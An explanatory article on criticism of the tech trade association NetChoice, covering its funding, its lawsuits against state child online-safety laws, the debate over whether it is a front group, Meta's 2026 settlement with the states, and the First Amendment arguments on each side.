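# Criticism of NetChoice by child safety, AI safety and reform advocates, and its replies

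## What NetChoice does and who objects to it

NetChoice is a trade association in Washington, D.C., that internet companies fund to lobby and litigate for them. Its members run many of the most heavily used internet services, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. It lobbies on children's online safety, privacy, taxes and artificial intelligence, and since 2021 it has repeatedly sued states to stop online-safety laws, usually before they take effect. Parent groups, privacy groups, state officials from both parties and AI safety advocates object to much of this. NetChoice replies that the laws it fights violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that it defends the rights of users as well as companies.

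### Origins, members and money

NetChoice started in 2001 with the support of online businesses that faced what NetChoice's *About Us* calls "barriers to e-commerce". Much of its early work was on issues unrelated to children, such as wine shipments across state lines, online real-estate brokerage and taxes on travel bookings. Its stated aim today is to "make the Internet safe for free enterprise and free expression". It rarely sued at first. According to Pluribus News' *The tech group challenging state efforts to protect kids online*, NetChoice sued Maine in 2009 over a law on young people's data, which the state later repealed, and challenged online sales-tax laws in six states in 2016.

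NetChoice began suing more often in 2021, when Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove posts and users. NetChoice and an allied trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws, and the two cases went to the Supreme Court. NetChoice opened a Litigation Center in March 2023. By September 2024, Pluribus News had counted ten suits since 2021, most of them about social media and youth safety. NetChoice (2025) reported ten new cases in 2025 alone.

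NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Minnesota over a law on warning labels, lists ten members with social media services that the law would cover: Automattic (the owner of Tumblr), Discord, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap, TikTok, X and YouTube. In January 2026, NetChoice's members also included Amazon, Airbnb, eBay, Netflix, PayPal, JPMorgan Chase and OpenAI. A few members are small, such as the blogging site Dreamwidth. TikTok left in May 2024 but was a member again by the time of the Minnesota suit in April 2026. Apple belongs to CCIA but not to NetChoice, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*.

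NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. It took in $22.6 million in 2024 and spent $21.5 million. Its revenue was $1.7 million in 2017 and $3.2 million in 2020, according to ProPublica's *Netchoice*, a database page of the group's tax filings. Revenue then rose to $14.6 million in 2021 and $34.1 million in 2022, and fell to $15.3 million in 2023. Nearly all the revenue came from contributions, a heading on the tax form that can include membership dues. Salaries and executive pay made up about $2.3 million of the $13.2 million that NetChoice spent in 2023.

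### From the committee room to the injunction

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a state legislature is considering a bill called the Night Video Act. It would bar websites that host users' videos from showing them to anyone under 16 after 10 p.m., so each site would need age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The attorney general could seek $2,500 for each violation, and the law would take effect on 1 January.

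NetChoice first testifies against a bill in committee, which it had done 530 times across the country by its own count in mid-2025. If the bill passes, NetChoice asks the governor for a veto in writing, as it did in Arkansas in 2023 and in Florida in 2024. Carl Szabo, then its general counsel, told Pluribus News that the first goal is to "advise and deter" lawmakers and that lawsuits are a "last resort". Deterrence works only if legislators expect a lawsuit to follow, and NetChoice's opponents more or less agree with Szabo about how it influences them. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that supports many of these laws, argues in EPIC's *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that NetChoice's influence "stems from its threats to sue".

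NetChoice testified against New York's S. 4505, a bill to put warning labels on social media, and objected that the labels were compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces a person or company to utter. The bill became law, and *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced that NetChoice had sued on 13 November 2026 with the same objection. NetChoice also argues that the state blocks protected speech when it makes users view the warnings, according to *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026).

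NetChoice would challenge the Night Video Act in federal court some weeks before 1 January. A suit like this, filed before the state has enforced the law against anyone, is called a pre-enforcement challenge. Courts normally want a plaintiff who has already suffered an injury, but in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the Supreme Court accepted a credible threat of one. The plaintiff must intend to do something the law forbids and have good reason to expect a penalty for it. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on this test to challenge a new Nebraska law that requires age checks and parental consent for social media accounts. The law carried penalties of $2,500 per violation and was then seven weeks from taking effect. Without the early suit, a company would have to obey a law it believed void, or break it and accumulate fines while it argued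 its case.

With the suit, NetChoice requests a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the judge decides the case. Before ruling on whether the Night Video Act is unconstitutional, the judge considers whether NetChoice will probably prove that it is, whether its members would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not later repair, and whether the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order. Courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable, so in speech cases the first question tends to settle the others, and a judge can block a popular law before any trial.

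Much of the ill feeling comes from the timing of NetChoice's lawsuits. NetChoice sued Ohio in January 2024, ten days before a parental-consent law was to take effect. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, called the suit "cowardly and disingenuous" after what he described as an effort to cooperate. Courts can rule within days, as in Ohio, or take months. In Virginia, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*, NetChoice sued on 17 November 2025 and won an injunction on 27 February 2026 against a law that limited children to an hour of social media a day unless a parent allowed more.

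Either side can appeal the injunction ruling immediately. NetChoice's Nebraska complaint cited seven district-court rulings against comparable state laws, all of which had been appealed. An appeals court may also stay (suspend) an injunction so that the law is in force during the appeal, and Florida obtained such a stay in 2025. If NetChoice wins the case after a final ruling, the judge can make the injunction permanent.

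### Why the defendant is nearly always an attorney general

A private party generally cannot sue a state in federal court, because the Constitution gives states immunity from most such suits. But under *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, a federal court may order a state official to stop enforcing an unconstitutional law. The theory is that an official who enforces a void law is acting without the state's authority. NetChoice therefore has to sue whoever would enforce the statute. Legislatures usually give that job to the attorney general, as in the imaginary Night Video Act and Nebraska's real law.

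NetChoice usually sues a state's attorney general as an officeholder rather than as an individual. In Vermont, for example, it sued Attorney General Charity Clark "in her official capacity" (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). The case name changes when a new attorney general takes office, which is why the Virginia suit began as *NetChoice v. Miyares* and is now *NetChoice v. Jones*.

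Of the 27 cases listed in the site menu above Foster's announcement, 25 have an attorney general's surname in their titles. The other two are against Chicago and Illinois. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax* (2026) reported that NetChoice challenged the city's tax on social media companies in an Illinois state court. NetChoice occasionally sues a second official along with the attorney general, such as Minnesota's health commissioner, who had issued the guidelines for the warning labels. These lawsuits affect how to read the criticism, because an attorney general who attacks NetChoice in the press is often its opponent in a live case, with a professional duty to defend the law at issue.

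### Standing and facial challenges

NetChoice hosts no videos, and the Night Video Act would never fine it. It can sue because of associational standing, the rule that lets an association sue on behalf of its members, within limits. The Supreme Court set the limits in *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977):

- at least one member could have sued in its own name;
- the case is germane to the association's purpose;
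- neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

A video site that is a member of NetChoice would meet the first condition, and a group that exists to promote online speech and commerce would easily meet the second. States focus on the last one. If a judge needs to know how each company's service works before ruling, the companies themselves may have to take part in the case. California won on this point in a case about personalised feeds for minors. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* explains that the trial court found NetChoice lacked standing for part of its claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. Meta, YouTube and TikTok then filed their own suits, as Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025) reports.

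Other states have made the same argument. The Georgia Attorney General (2026) contends that NetChoice lacks standing to sue on behalf of its members and cannot assert the rights of their users either. Business groups have defended NetChoice. CCIA (2026) joined a brief warning that a narrower rule would "improperly curtail long-recognized avenues for constitutional review". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief NetChoice v. Murrill Fifth Circuit* (2026), a written argument by a non-party to the case, adds that an association can protect companies from official retaliation when they challenge the government.

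Standing also affects which kind of challenge NetChoice can bring. In an as-applied challenge, it asks the court to stop the state from enforcing a law against particular services. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in all or a substantial share of its applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned the Florida and Texas laws, the Supreme Court said that judges hearing a facial challenge must first work out everything the law covers, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and then weigh those against the constitutional ones. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done this.

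A facial challenge to the Night Video Act would have to look past YouTube, because the law also covers a knitting forum where members post clips, a site for recorded lectures, and perhaps a shop with customer videos. If the curfew is lawful for most of these, the facial challenge fails even if the curfew is unlawful for YouTube. NetChoice therefore faces a trade-off. A facial claim suits an association because it turns more on the text of the law, but it requires proof about the law's whole reach. An as-applied claim requires less proof about other services but more evidence from individual members. One option is to plead both, and MLex's *NetChoice, CCIA say Florida social media law is facially unconstitutional* (2026) shows the two groups doing that in Florida.

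### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

After these hurdles, the judge must decide how strictly to review the law. As first drafted, the Night Video Act treats a cookery lesson and a political speech alike, which makes it what lawyers call content-neutral. Such laws usually face intermediate scrutiny, meaning they must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. Children's sleep is plausibly an important interest. The state would still have to show that the curfew helps, but not that every gentler measure would fail, and it might well win.

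If the legislature adds an exemption for news and sport, what a 15-year-old may watch at 11 p.m. will depend on the subject of the video, which makes the law content-based. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. This is the hardest constitutional test, and it requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The judge would ask why parents could not use the controls already on phones and home routers. NetChoice made that argument in Nebraska, with pages of examples from Apple, Google, Verizon and others. If such tools would serve the purpose nearly as well, the judge would strike down the amended Act.

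Because so much depends on whether a law is content-based or content-neutral, the two sides dispute the question in almost every case. A federal court in Arkansas held in 2025 that the state's age-verification law was content-based and failed strict scrutiny. EPIC accuses NetChoice of "reimagining content-neutral data and design regulations as limits on content", referring to laws such as Vermont's age-appropriate design code. Such codes require online services that children are likely to use to be designed with children's interests in mind. NetChoice argues that choosing, ranking and displaying other people's posts is itself expression, so a rule about design can also be a rule about speech.

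### The critics and their charges

Parent and child safety groups are among the most persistent critics. When NetChoice opened its Litigation Center, Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action said technology companies would "do and spend whatever it takes" to stop reforms that protect children. Reform groups, which want tighter rules across the industry, include Accountable Tech and EPIC. Nicole Gill, Accountable Tech's executive director, accused NetChoice of a "larger agenda" to overturn technology regulation nationwide. Among attorneys general, California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat and a frequent defendant in NetChoice's lawsuits, has called its approach a "burn-it-all strategy". Legislators from both parties have also complained. Jordan Teuscher, a Republican in the Utah House, told Pluribus News that NetChoice and its members play "good cop, bad cop", with the companies sounding helpful while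 their association fights the bill. AI safety advocates are the newest critics, and include Encode, a youth-founded group that campaigns for state laws on advanced AI of a kind NetChoice has opposed.

NetChoice's critics make three main charges. They say it hides its backers so that large companies can fight laws without being publicly blamed. They also say it blocks protections for children that voters and legislators of both parties support, and that it is now doing the same to laws on AI.

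## Is NetChoice a front group for large technology companies?

A front group presents itself as independent while serving backers whose role it hides or plays down. Critics who apply the label to NetChoice rely on three premises:

1. Large technology companies fund NetChoice.
2. NetChoice opposes laws that those companies support in public, or at least do not openly fight.
3. NetChoice's role hides theirs.

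The first premise is easy to accept, since nearly all of NetChoice's revenue comes from contributions and its members include Meta, Google and Amazon. The charge depends mostly on the third premise, concealment, because the other conduct is ordinary for a trade association. Every trade association takes companies' money and argues for them, and a large one will sometimes oppose a law that some of its members like.

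### Accountable Tech's pairs of words and actions

Accountable Tech's *The Two Faces of Big Tech*, published in early 2024, is the fullest version of the charge. It lists dated statements by a company under "public claims" beside dated actions by NetChoice under "private actions". Accountable Tech attributes NetChoice's actions to the company because the company pays NetChoice.

NetChoice differed most clearly from Snap and X over the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill in Congress that would require platforms to reduce specific harms to minors. In July 2023, NetChoice urged the Senate to reject the bill, saying it would hand "parenting over to bureaucrats". Snap endorsed KOSA on 25 January 2024, and Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X, endorsed it on 31 January. On 5 February, NetChoice argued in an article that its court cases in California, Arkansas and Ohio showed KOSA's legal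 problems.

Accountable Tech exaggerates when it describes this as "funding lawsuits to overturn KOSA". Congress had not passed KOSA, and the article it cites is about suits over state laws. Still, two members publicly backed the bill while the association they paid kept campaigning against it.

Google's case is less clear-cut. In October 2023 Google praised legislative models "based on age-appropriate design principles". NetChoice had sued California ten months earlier over the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act and had testified against a similar bill in Minnesota. Carl Szabo, then NetChoice's general counsel, had called such codes "an absolute virus spreading across the country". Google could reply that it endorsed principles and not California's statute, but a company that favours laws of this kind would probably dislike that description of them.

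The comparisons for Meta and TikTok are weak because neither company had endorsed the state laws at issue. Meta said it gives parents tools to supervise their children, which is compatible with opposing laws in Arkansas and Utah that require parental consent. TikTok said it works to keep children under 13 off its service, but the Ohio law that NetChoice challenged covered everyone under 16.

Accountable Tech also counts at least 27 states where NetChoice is "actively working to overturn tech regulations". More than half of the supporting links lead to testimony or letters against bills, which were attempts to prevent regulations rather than overturn them. The New York link is about an antitrust bill, and the Montana link is about a ban on TikTok. The count fairly measures how widely NetChoice lobbies, but not how many laws it has attacked. Accountable Tech lists Apple among the companies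 working through NetChoice, but Apple belongs to CCIA instead.

The opening line accuses the industry of a "shadow campaign". The same phrase is in the title of a messaging memo, Accountable Tech and Tech Justice Law Project's *New Message Research* (2024), so it is probably campaign language. The press reports that Accountable Tech quotes as proof of "private actions" do not describe anything very secretive. One, on the Utah suit, identifies NetChoice as a group representing Google, Meta, TikTok and X.

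### Revenue growth

When NetChoice sued over Maryland's design code in February 2025, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, said that Meta, Google, X, Snap and Amazon had "bought and paid for" the lawsuit. It cited Bloomberg figures that put NetChoice's revenue at just over $3 million in 2020 and $34 million in 2022, and attributed the growth to a "war on kids' online safety".

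NetChoice's tax filings confirm the figures, but the explanation does not fit the dates well. NetChoice's main lawsuits in 2021 and 2022 were against the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, and it did not sue over California's design code until mid-December 2022. In 2023, when it opened its Litigation Center and sued Arkansas and Utah over child-safety laws, its revenue fell by more than half. NetChoice was lobbying on children's bills throughout, so some of the earlier money may have been for that work, but the totals do not show how much.

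The growth does support the first premise, since contributors increased NetChoice's income more than tenfold in two years. The public filings do not show which contributors were responsible, because business leagues need not publish what each member pays. The Tech Oversight Project's claim about five particular companies is therefore an inference from the member list, though a plausible one given who would benefit from the Maryland suit. The missing payment figures are also some of the better evidence for concealment, because the public can find out who NetChoice's members are but not which of them contribute the most.

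### Carl Szabo's testimony in Maryland

On 8 March 2023 Szabo spoke against SB 844, a design-code bill, before the Maryland Senate's finance committee. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that he did not mention his job at NetChoice. He introduced himself as a "lifelong Maryland resident" and a parent whose wife is a child therapist, and said the bill would "really harm my family". Senator Benjamin Kramer, a sponsor of the bill, challenged him for not saying that he represented the industry. Szabo answered, "I don't work for Big Tech", and said that NetChoice was itself a small business, with 11 staff and modest revenue.

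The Tech Oversight Project says Szabo "lied and failed to identify his role", but the written record identifies him as representing NetChoice. In *Maryland SB 844 Opposition Testimony*, Szabo (2023) gave his title and employer at the top of the first page and told the committee that NetChoice was suing California over a nearly identical law. His testimony on the House version, *Maryland HB 901 Opposition Testimony* (2023), had the same heading. The official witness list, Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2023), lists him as "Szabo, Carl", of NetChoice, opposed to the bill.

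So the senators had his affiliation in writing before he spoke. Someone listening to the hearing would not have known it until Kramer stepped in, and Szabo's answers then were misleading at best. Meta and Google did not pay his salary, but they were members of the association that did, which had taken in $34.1 million the year before. The episode is good evidence that a senior NetChoice officer played down the group's backers to legislators, but it does little to show that NetChoice hid its involvement.

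Similarly, the Tech Transparency Project found that employees of IMDb and Goodreads filed declarations supporting NetChoice's California suit without mentioning that Amazon, a NetChoice member, owns both services.

### Payments to groups that filed amicus briefs

NetChoice also gave more than $800,000 to groups that later backed its arguments in the Florida and Texas cases, according to The Intercept's *The Gaping Hole in Supreme Court Rules* (2024). The Intercept calculated the total from NetChoice's 2022 tax filing. The largest payment was $450,000 to TechFreedom, a technology think tank, which filed a Supreme Court brief supporting NetChoice in December 2023. The Competitive Enterprise Institute received $150,000, and the Goldwater Institute, the Pelican Institute and the National Taxpayers Union received between $15,000 and $85,000 each. None of the groups mentioned the money in their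 briefs.

The Supreme Court's rules probably did not require the groups to disclose NetChoice's funding. A group that files an amicus brief must disclose contributions intended to pay for preparing or submitting that brief. NetChoice had marked its payments to TechFreedom and the Competitive Enterprise Institute as being for "general operations", so they fell outside the rule. NetChoice spokesperson Krista Chavez told The Intercept that the organization gives groups "general support with no strings attached" and had not funded any of the briefs. Ari Cohn of TechFreedom said that "nobody may purchase our opinions or legal positions".

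Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed a broader rule, under which groups would disclose any contribution from the past year that exceeded $100,000 or 3 per cent of their revenue. Even that rule might have missed NetChoice's payment to TechFreedom, because NetChoice made it in 2022 and TechFreedom filed its brief at the end of 2023.

Chavez and Cohn may well be right that NetChoice's money did not buy anyone's arguments. Free-market groups tend to oppose regulation whoever funds them, and they were a small part of NetChoice's support. NetChoice thanked 127 signatories of 44 supporting briefs in the two cases. But a judge could not have learned from TechFreedom's brief that NetChoice, a party to the litigation, had given the think tank $450,000. This is the most clearly hidden financial link in the dispute, but the money went from NetChoice to other groups, so it does not show that technology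 companies were hiding behind NetChoice.

### Public membership and independent allies

NetChoice publishes a list of its members, which is the simplest reply to the charge that it is a front group. The rules on associational standing also give it a reason to name some members in its lawsuits, as it did in Minnesota.

The companies also act under their own names. The Tech Transparency Project, a critic of the companies, found that Google and Meta had registered to lobby on a New Jersey design-code bill, that Amazon and TikTok had hired lobbyists for one in New York, and that a Meta representative had testified against a Texas bill on parental consent. In November 2025 Meta itself sued California over the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors. Meta (2025) relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* to argue that the limits unconstitutionally stopped it from curating posts for users aged 13 to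 17. Meta was willing to make NetChoice's argument in public, but it sued only after the courts had ruled that NetChoice lacked standing to make part of that challenge for its members.

A second reply is that trade associations exist to speak for their members. Members may also have a respectable reason to let an association take the lead, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says this protects them from retaliation by officials. But this partly supports the critics, because an association that shields companies from officials' anger will also shield them from the public's.

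NetChoice can also point to allies with no obvious stake in its members' profits. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed briefs supporting its challenge to Arkansas's age-verification law. The EFF supported it again in Mississippi, and the ACLU joined it in asking Florida's governor to veto restrictions on teenagers' accounts. Their support shows that people can reach NetChoice's conclusions on principle, but it doesn't explain why NetChoice's members pay for the lawsuits. Not all civil-liberties groups agree with NetChoice, either. EPIC's *Supreme Court Deals Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign* (2024) accused it of seeking a ruling that platforms' design choices are "wholly protected expression". EPIC had opposed such a ruling in its own brief.

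### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta gave critics a new example of a company and its trade association apparently acting at odds. Dozens of states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. A trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August, and eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing.

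The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports a guaranteed payment of at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if Meta's main competitors accept comparable protections. Other reported totals differ, partly because Meta made a separate agreement with Texas. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) puts the two deals together at about $18 billion.

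Several of the Meta settlement's terms resemble rules that NetChoice has sued to block. The table draws on the California Attorney General's summary in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and on Zweifel-Keegan's comparison with state laws in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals.

| Measure | What Meta accepted for users under 18 | Similar state rule that NetChoice has challenged |
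|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours unless a parent lifts it; one hour if rivals agree to similar terms | Virginia: one hour unless a parent allows more |
| Age assurance | Within a year, Meta may mistake fewer than 10% of users aged 16–17, and 3% of those aged 13–15, for adults | Utah: 95% accuracy |
| Like counts | Hidden by default | California: limits on minors' view of like counts |
| Feed | A non-personalised feed as an option | New York: a non-personalised feed by default, unless a parent consents |
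| Night-time alerts | Off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | New York: limits on overnight alerts, with a say for parents |

The match is closest on daily limits. If Meta's rivals join, it will apply the same one-hour default that NetChoice persuaded a court to block in Virginia. Meta gave up much less on feeds, because teenagers will still get a personalised feed unless they opt out.

### Why Meta can agree to what a state cannot order

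The First Amendment restricts governments, so Meta may hide like counts or lock teenagers out at midnight on its own initiative, and users could not sue it for censorship under the Constitution. When a statute requires the same measures, the state is restricting the company and must justify the rule under whichever level of scrutiny applies. The rule also binds every company it covers. In NetChoice's California case, the Ninth Circuit blocked the provision on like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors' mental health. That ruling does not prevent Meta from adopting much the same measure, as it has now agreed to do.

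In its settlement with the states, Meta gave up defences it could have raised at trial, and in return the states dropped their claims. The two sides filed the terms as a consent judgment, a court order that the parties have agreed on. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that it is unclear whether anyone, even the users affected, can legally challenge the judgment.

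Some free-speech lawyers think this is too lenient on the states. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, Kosseff (2026) calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to restrict speech that they could not restrict themselves. Meta had warned that it might face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so Kosseff doubts that its consent was voluntary. He adds that Meta should not be able to waive the rights of millions of users. Masnick (2026), a technology writer who had given a declaration supporting NetChoice's California suit, likewise says no government could have mandated the changes Meta agreed to. The EFF also criticised the deal, chiefly for its effect on teenagers without a safe relationship with their parents, so it evidently does not simply follow Meta's interests.

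If Kosseff is right about the pressure, the settlement is weak evidence of what Meta wants, because a company that signs in the second week of a trial has not endorsed the terms in the way that Snap endorsed KOSA. But Meta went further than it had to. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that within hours it published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections, which it called a "new industry standard". They also report that state or federal laws imposing equivalent duties would count towards the industry-wide adoption the settlement envisages. So Meta has signed a deal that treats legislation as an acceptable way to bind its rivals.

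Child-safety advocates pointed to the contrast. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns against commercial pressure on children, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had in effect admitted that law enforcers can regulate its platform design. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned critic, said that the industry used to ask people to trust companies' own safety measures, while Meta now says that one company acting alone is not enough. NetChoice does not appear to have commented publicly on the settlement.

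The states still want legislation. Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) notes that the settlement binds only Meta. Its terms also expire after ten years. About two months after the settlement, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass further protections, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

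NetChoice continued to sue states. *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026) reports that it sued in November 2026 to block New York's rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts, which are due to take effect on 25 January. It sued Vermont over its design code the same month. Some of its objections are consistent with Meta's settlement, in which Meta negotiated numerical targets. NetChoice complains that Vermont does not define the "proportionate age assurance" it demands, and Sugue notes that the group also objects to the lack of a safe harbour for companies that choose one method over another. NetChoice's other main objection is that age checks would make websites collect sensitive information from all users, including adults. Ruane and Kosseff say the same of the checks that Meta has accepted, so this objection, if sound, also counts against Meta's settlement.

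### Which senses of the label fit

NetChoice is not a front group in the strict sense, because a legislator can easily find out whose interests it represents. It publishes its members' names and identifies some of them in its legal complaints. Reporters routinely mention them, and the largest have lobbied or sued under their own names over similar measures.

NetChoice better fits a weaker sense of "front group," in that it lets companies keep some distance from unpopular positions and has at times encouraged people to overlook the connection. Szabo's oral testimony is the clearest example. NetChoice also doesn't publish how much each member contributes, which has a similar effect. Snap and X got credit for supporting KOSA while their association worked against it. Other trade associations offer their members the same advantage, so this criticism applies to business lobbying in general as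 much as to NetChoice.

It is unclear how much the largest members direct what NetChoice does. Records of who approves its lawsuits and what each member pays would do much to clarify this. Without them, critics can show that Meta and Google fund NetChoice and benefit from many of its cases, but not that either company decides which cases it brings.

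## Does NetChoice block popular protections or defend constitutional rights?

The critics' second charge is that NetChoice stops laws that legislators of both parties passed and that most voters seemed to want. This charge doesn't depend on who controls NetChoice or whether it hides anything. NetChoice doesn't deny stopping such laws, but answers that they violate the First Amendment, however popular they are.

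### The democratic objection

Colorado's 2024 law on health notices is typical of the laws NetChoice challenges. It required platforms to show a pop-up notice to users under 18 who had spent an hour on the service that day, or who were on it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and to repeat the notice every 30 minutes. NetChoice sued in August 2025. Beecher Local's *Lawmakers, policy groups react to social media warning suit* quotes sponsors from both parties defending the law. Rose Pugliese, the Republican leader in the state House, said parents "cannot tackle these challenges on our own". Judy Amabile, a Democratic senator, compared the notices to warnings on other consumer products. Jake Williams, who runs Healthier Colorado, the advocacy group that led the campaign for the bill, said social media companies want "unfettered access to our kids' brains".

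Shelby Knox of ParentsTogether Action made much the same complaint when NetChoice opened its Litigation Center. Attorneys general of both parties also describe the lawsuits as a contest between companies and families. When an appeals court let Georgia enforce its law on children's accounts, the state's Republican attorney general, Chris Carr, called the ruling "a major win for Georgia families" (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*). The office of Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, told Courthouse News that the companies opposing its law had designed platforms "to keep our kids' eyes glued to the screen".

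These laws are popular with elected officials. Mississippi's legislature passed its age-verification law unanimously. In September 2024 a bipartisan group of 42 state attorneys general called for warning labels on social media, as LexisNexis (2024) reported.

There is less evidence about voters. In a poll commissioned by Healthier Colorado, 90% of the state's voters said social media harmed young people's mental health, and 69% supported the new law after the pollsters described it. Healthier Colorado is an advocacy group, and the 69% may depend on how the pollsters described the law. Even if both figures are accurate, at least a fifth of voters saw harm but did not support the law.

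Some legislators also resent lectures on constitutional law from a lobbyist. Carl Szabo told a Maryland legislative committee in 2024 that an unconstitutional law "will protect zero children". According to Pluribus News, the committee's Democratic chair, C.T. Wilson, replied that he would "take an ass-whooping in court" but not in his own committee. Maryland passed its design code, and NetChoice sued the following year.

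### Majorities, parents and anonymity

Szabo's remark contains NetChoice's main reply, which is that the First Amendment limits what majorities can do and protects children as well as adults. When a federal court permanently blocked Louisiana's age-verification law in December 2025, NetChoice highlighted the court's statement that the state has no "free-floating power" to limit the ideas that children encounter. Even a unanimous vote can't make an unconstitutional law valid, so the reply is sound if NetChoice is right about the law, which depends on the court rulings.

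NetChoice also argues that parents should decide what their children do online. In its Colorado complaint, it said the state could have given parents the health information directly, because they already "have a wealth of choices" for supervising their children. NetChoice promotes its own alternative, the Digital Safety Shield for America.

But many of the laws NetChoice challenges, including those in Ohio, Georgia and Virginia, also leave the decision to parents. The disagreement is about the default. Under these laws, a teenager stays off a service, or under a time limit, until a parent consents, whereas NetChoice wants teenagers to have access until a parent objects. In a NetChoice statement, Paul Taske, who directs its Litigation Center, calls Ohio's requirement a "government-mandated permission slip".

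The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. It said that such laws impose the state's authority, subject to a parent's veto, rather than enforce parental authority. Pugliese's remark is a practical answer to this, because some parents lack the time or knowledge to use the available controls, and their children get whatever the default is.

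In June 2026 a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental-consent rule but left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

NetChoice's objection to collecting data from all users is also about anonymity, since adults could no longer read lawful speech without proving their age. Sugue notes that in its Vermont case, NetChoice connects this point to wider worries about how identity-verification companies handle data.

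Mississippi provides some evidence that such laws can limit adults' access to social media. Shortly after the Supreme Court let the state enforce its law in August 2025, Bluesky and Nextdoor announced that they would block all internet addresses there, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). Such a block shuts out adults as well as children, although the law did not require either company to leave. The anonymity argument is weaker against warning labels, which NetChoice challenges mainly as compelled speech.

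### Facial challenges and product design

EPIC accuses NetChoice of treating design rules as speech rules and of asking judges to block whole laws based on guesses about how they will work. Iorio (2024) set out the second argument in *Far From a Punt*, about two weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*. She quotes Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, which called facial challenges "disfavored" partly because they threaten to "short circuit the democratic process". A judge who blocks an entire law may also block lawful uses of it.

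Iorio's main example is California's design code. NetChoice conceded that the code applied to "the vast majority of companies operating online", listed ten categories of them, then argued as though the code affected them all in the same way. NetChoice also treated autoplay as protected expression without explaining what autoplay expresses.

Iorio also disputes NetChoice's view that the code's impact assessments required companies to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. She reads them as requiring companies to examine how their design and data practices might expose children to such content, but to reduce only the risks that came from data practices. This matters because requiring a company to study autoplay is much further from censorship than requiring it to suppress posts.

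The Ninth Circuit's later rulings support Iorio only in part. In August 2024 the court kept the block on the impact assessments, the provision she defended in most detail, reasoning that they would force companies to give opinions about harm to children. It lifted the block on the rest of the code. The trial judge blocked the code again in 2025, but the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order on 12 March 2026. Both times, NetChoice failed to justify blocking much of the rest of the code. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that facial challengers "must clear a high bar" and that NetChoice was "presumably aware" of what the court expected.

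Georgia's case fits her criticism better. The state's law makes platforms verify all users' ages, get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account, and limit the personal data they use to advertise to those children. On 15 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, reversed an injunction against the law. According to the opinion, quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), NetChoice had named some members that the law covered, such as Reddit and Dreamwidth, but "hasn't provided even a full list", and it had not named any covered sites that host unprotected speech. The judges therefore could not compare the law's valid and invalid uses.

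They also rejected the trial judge's conclusion that the law was too vague, because NetChoice had never made that claim and the trial court had raised it unprompted. Carr's "major win" lets Georgia enforce the law, but the judges held only that NetChoice had failed to prove it unconstitutional.

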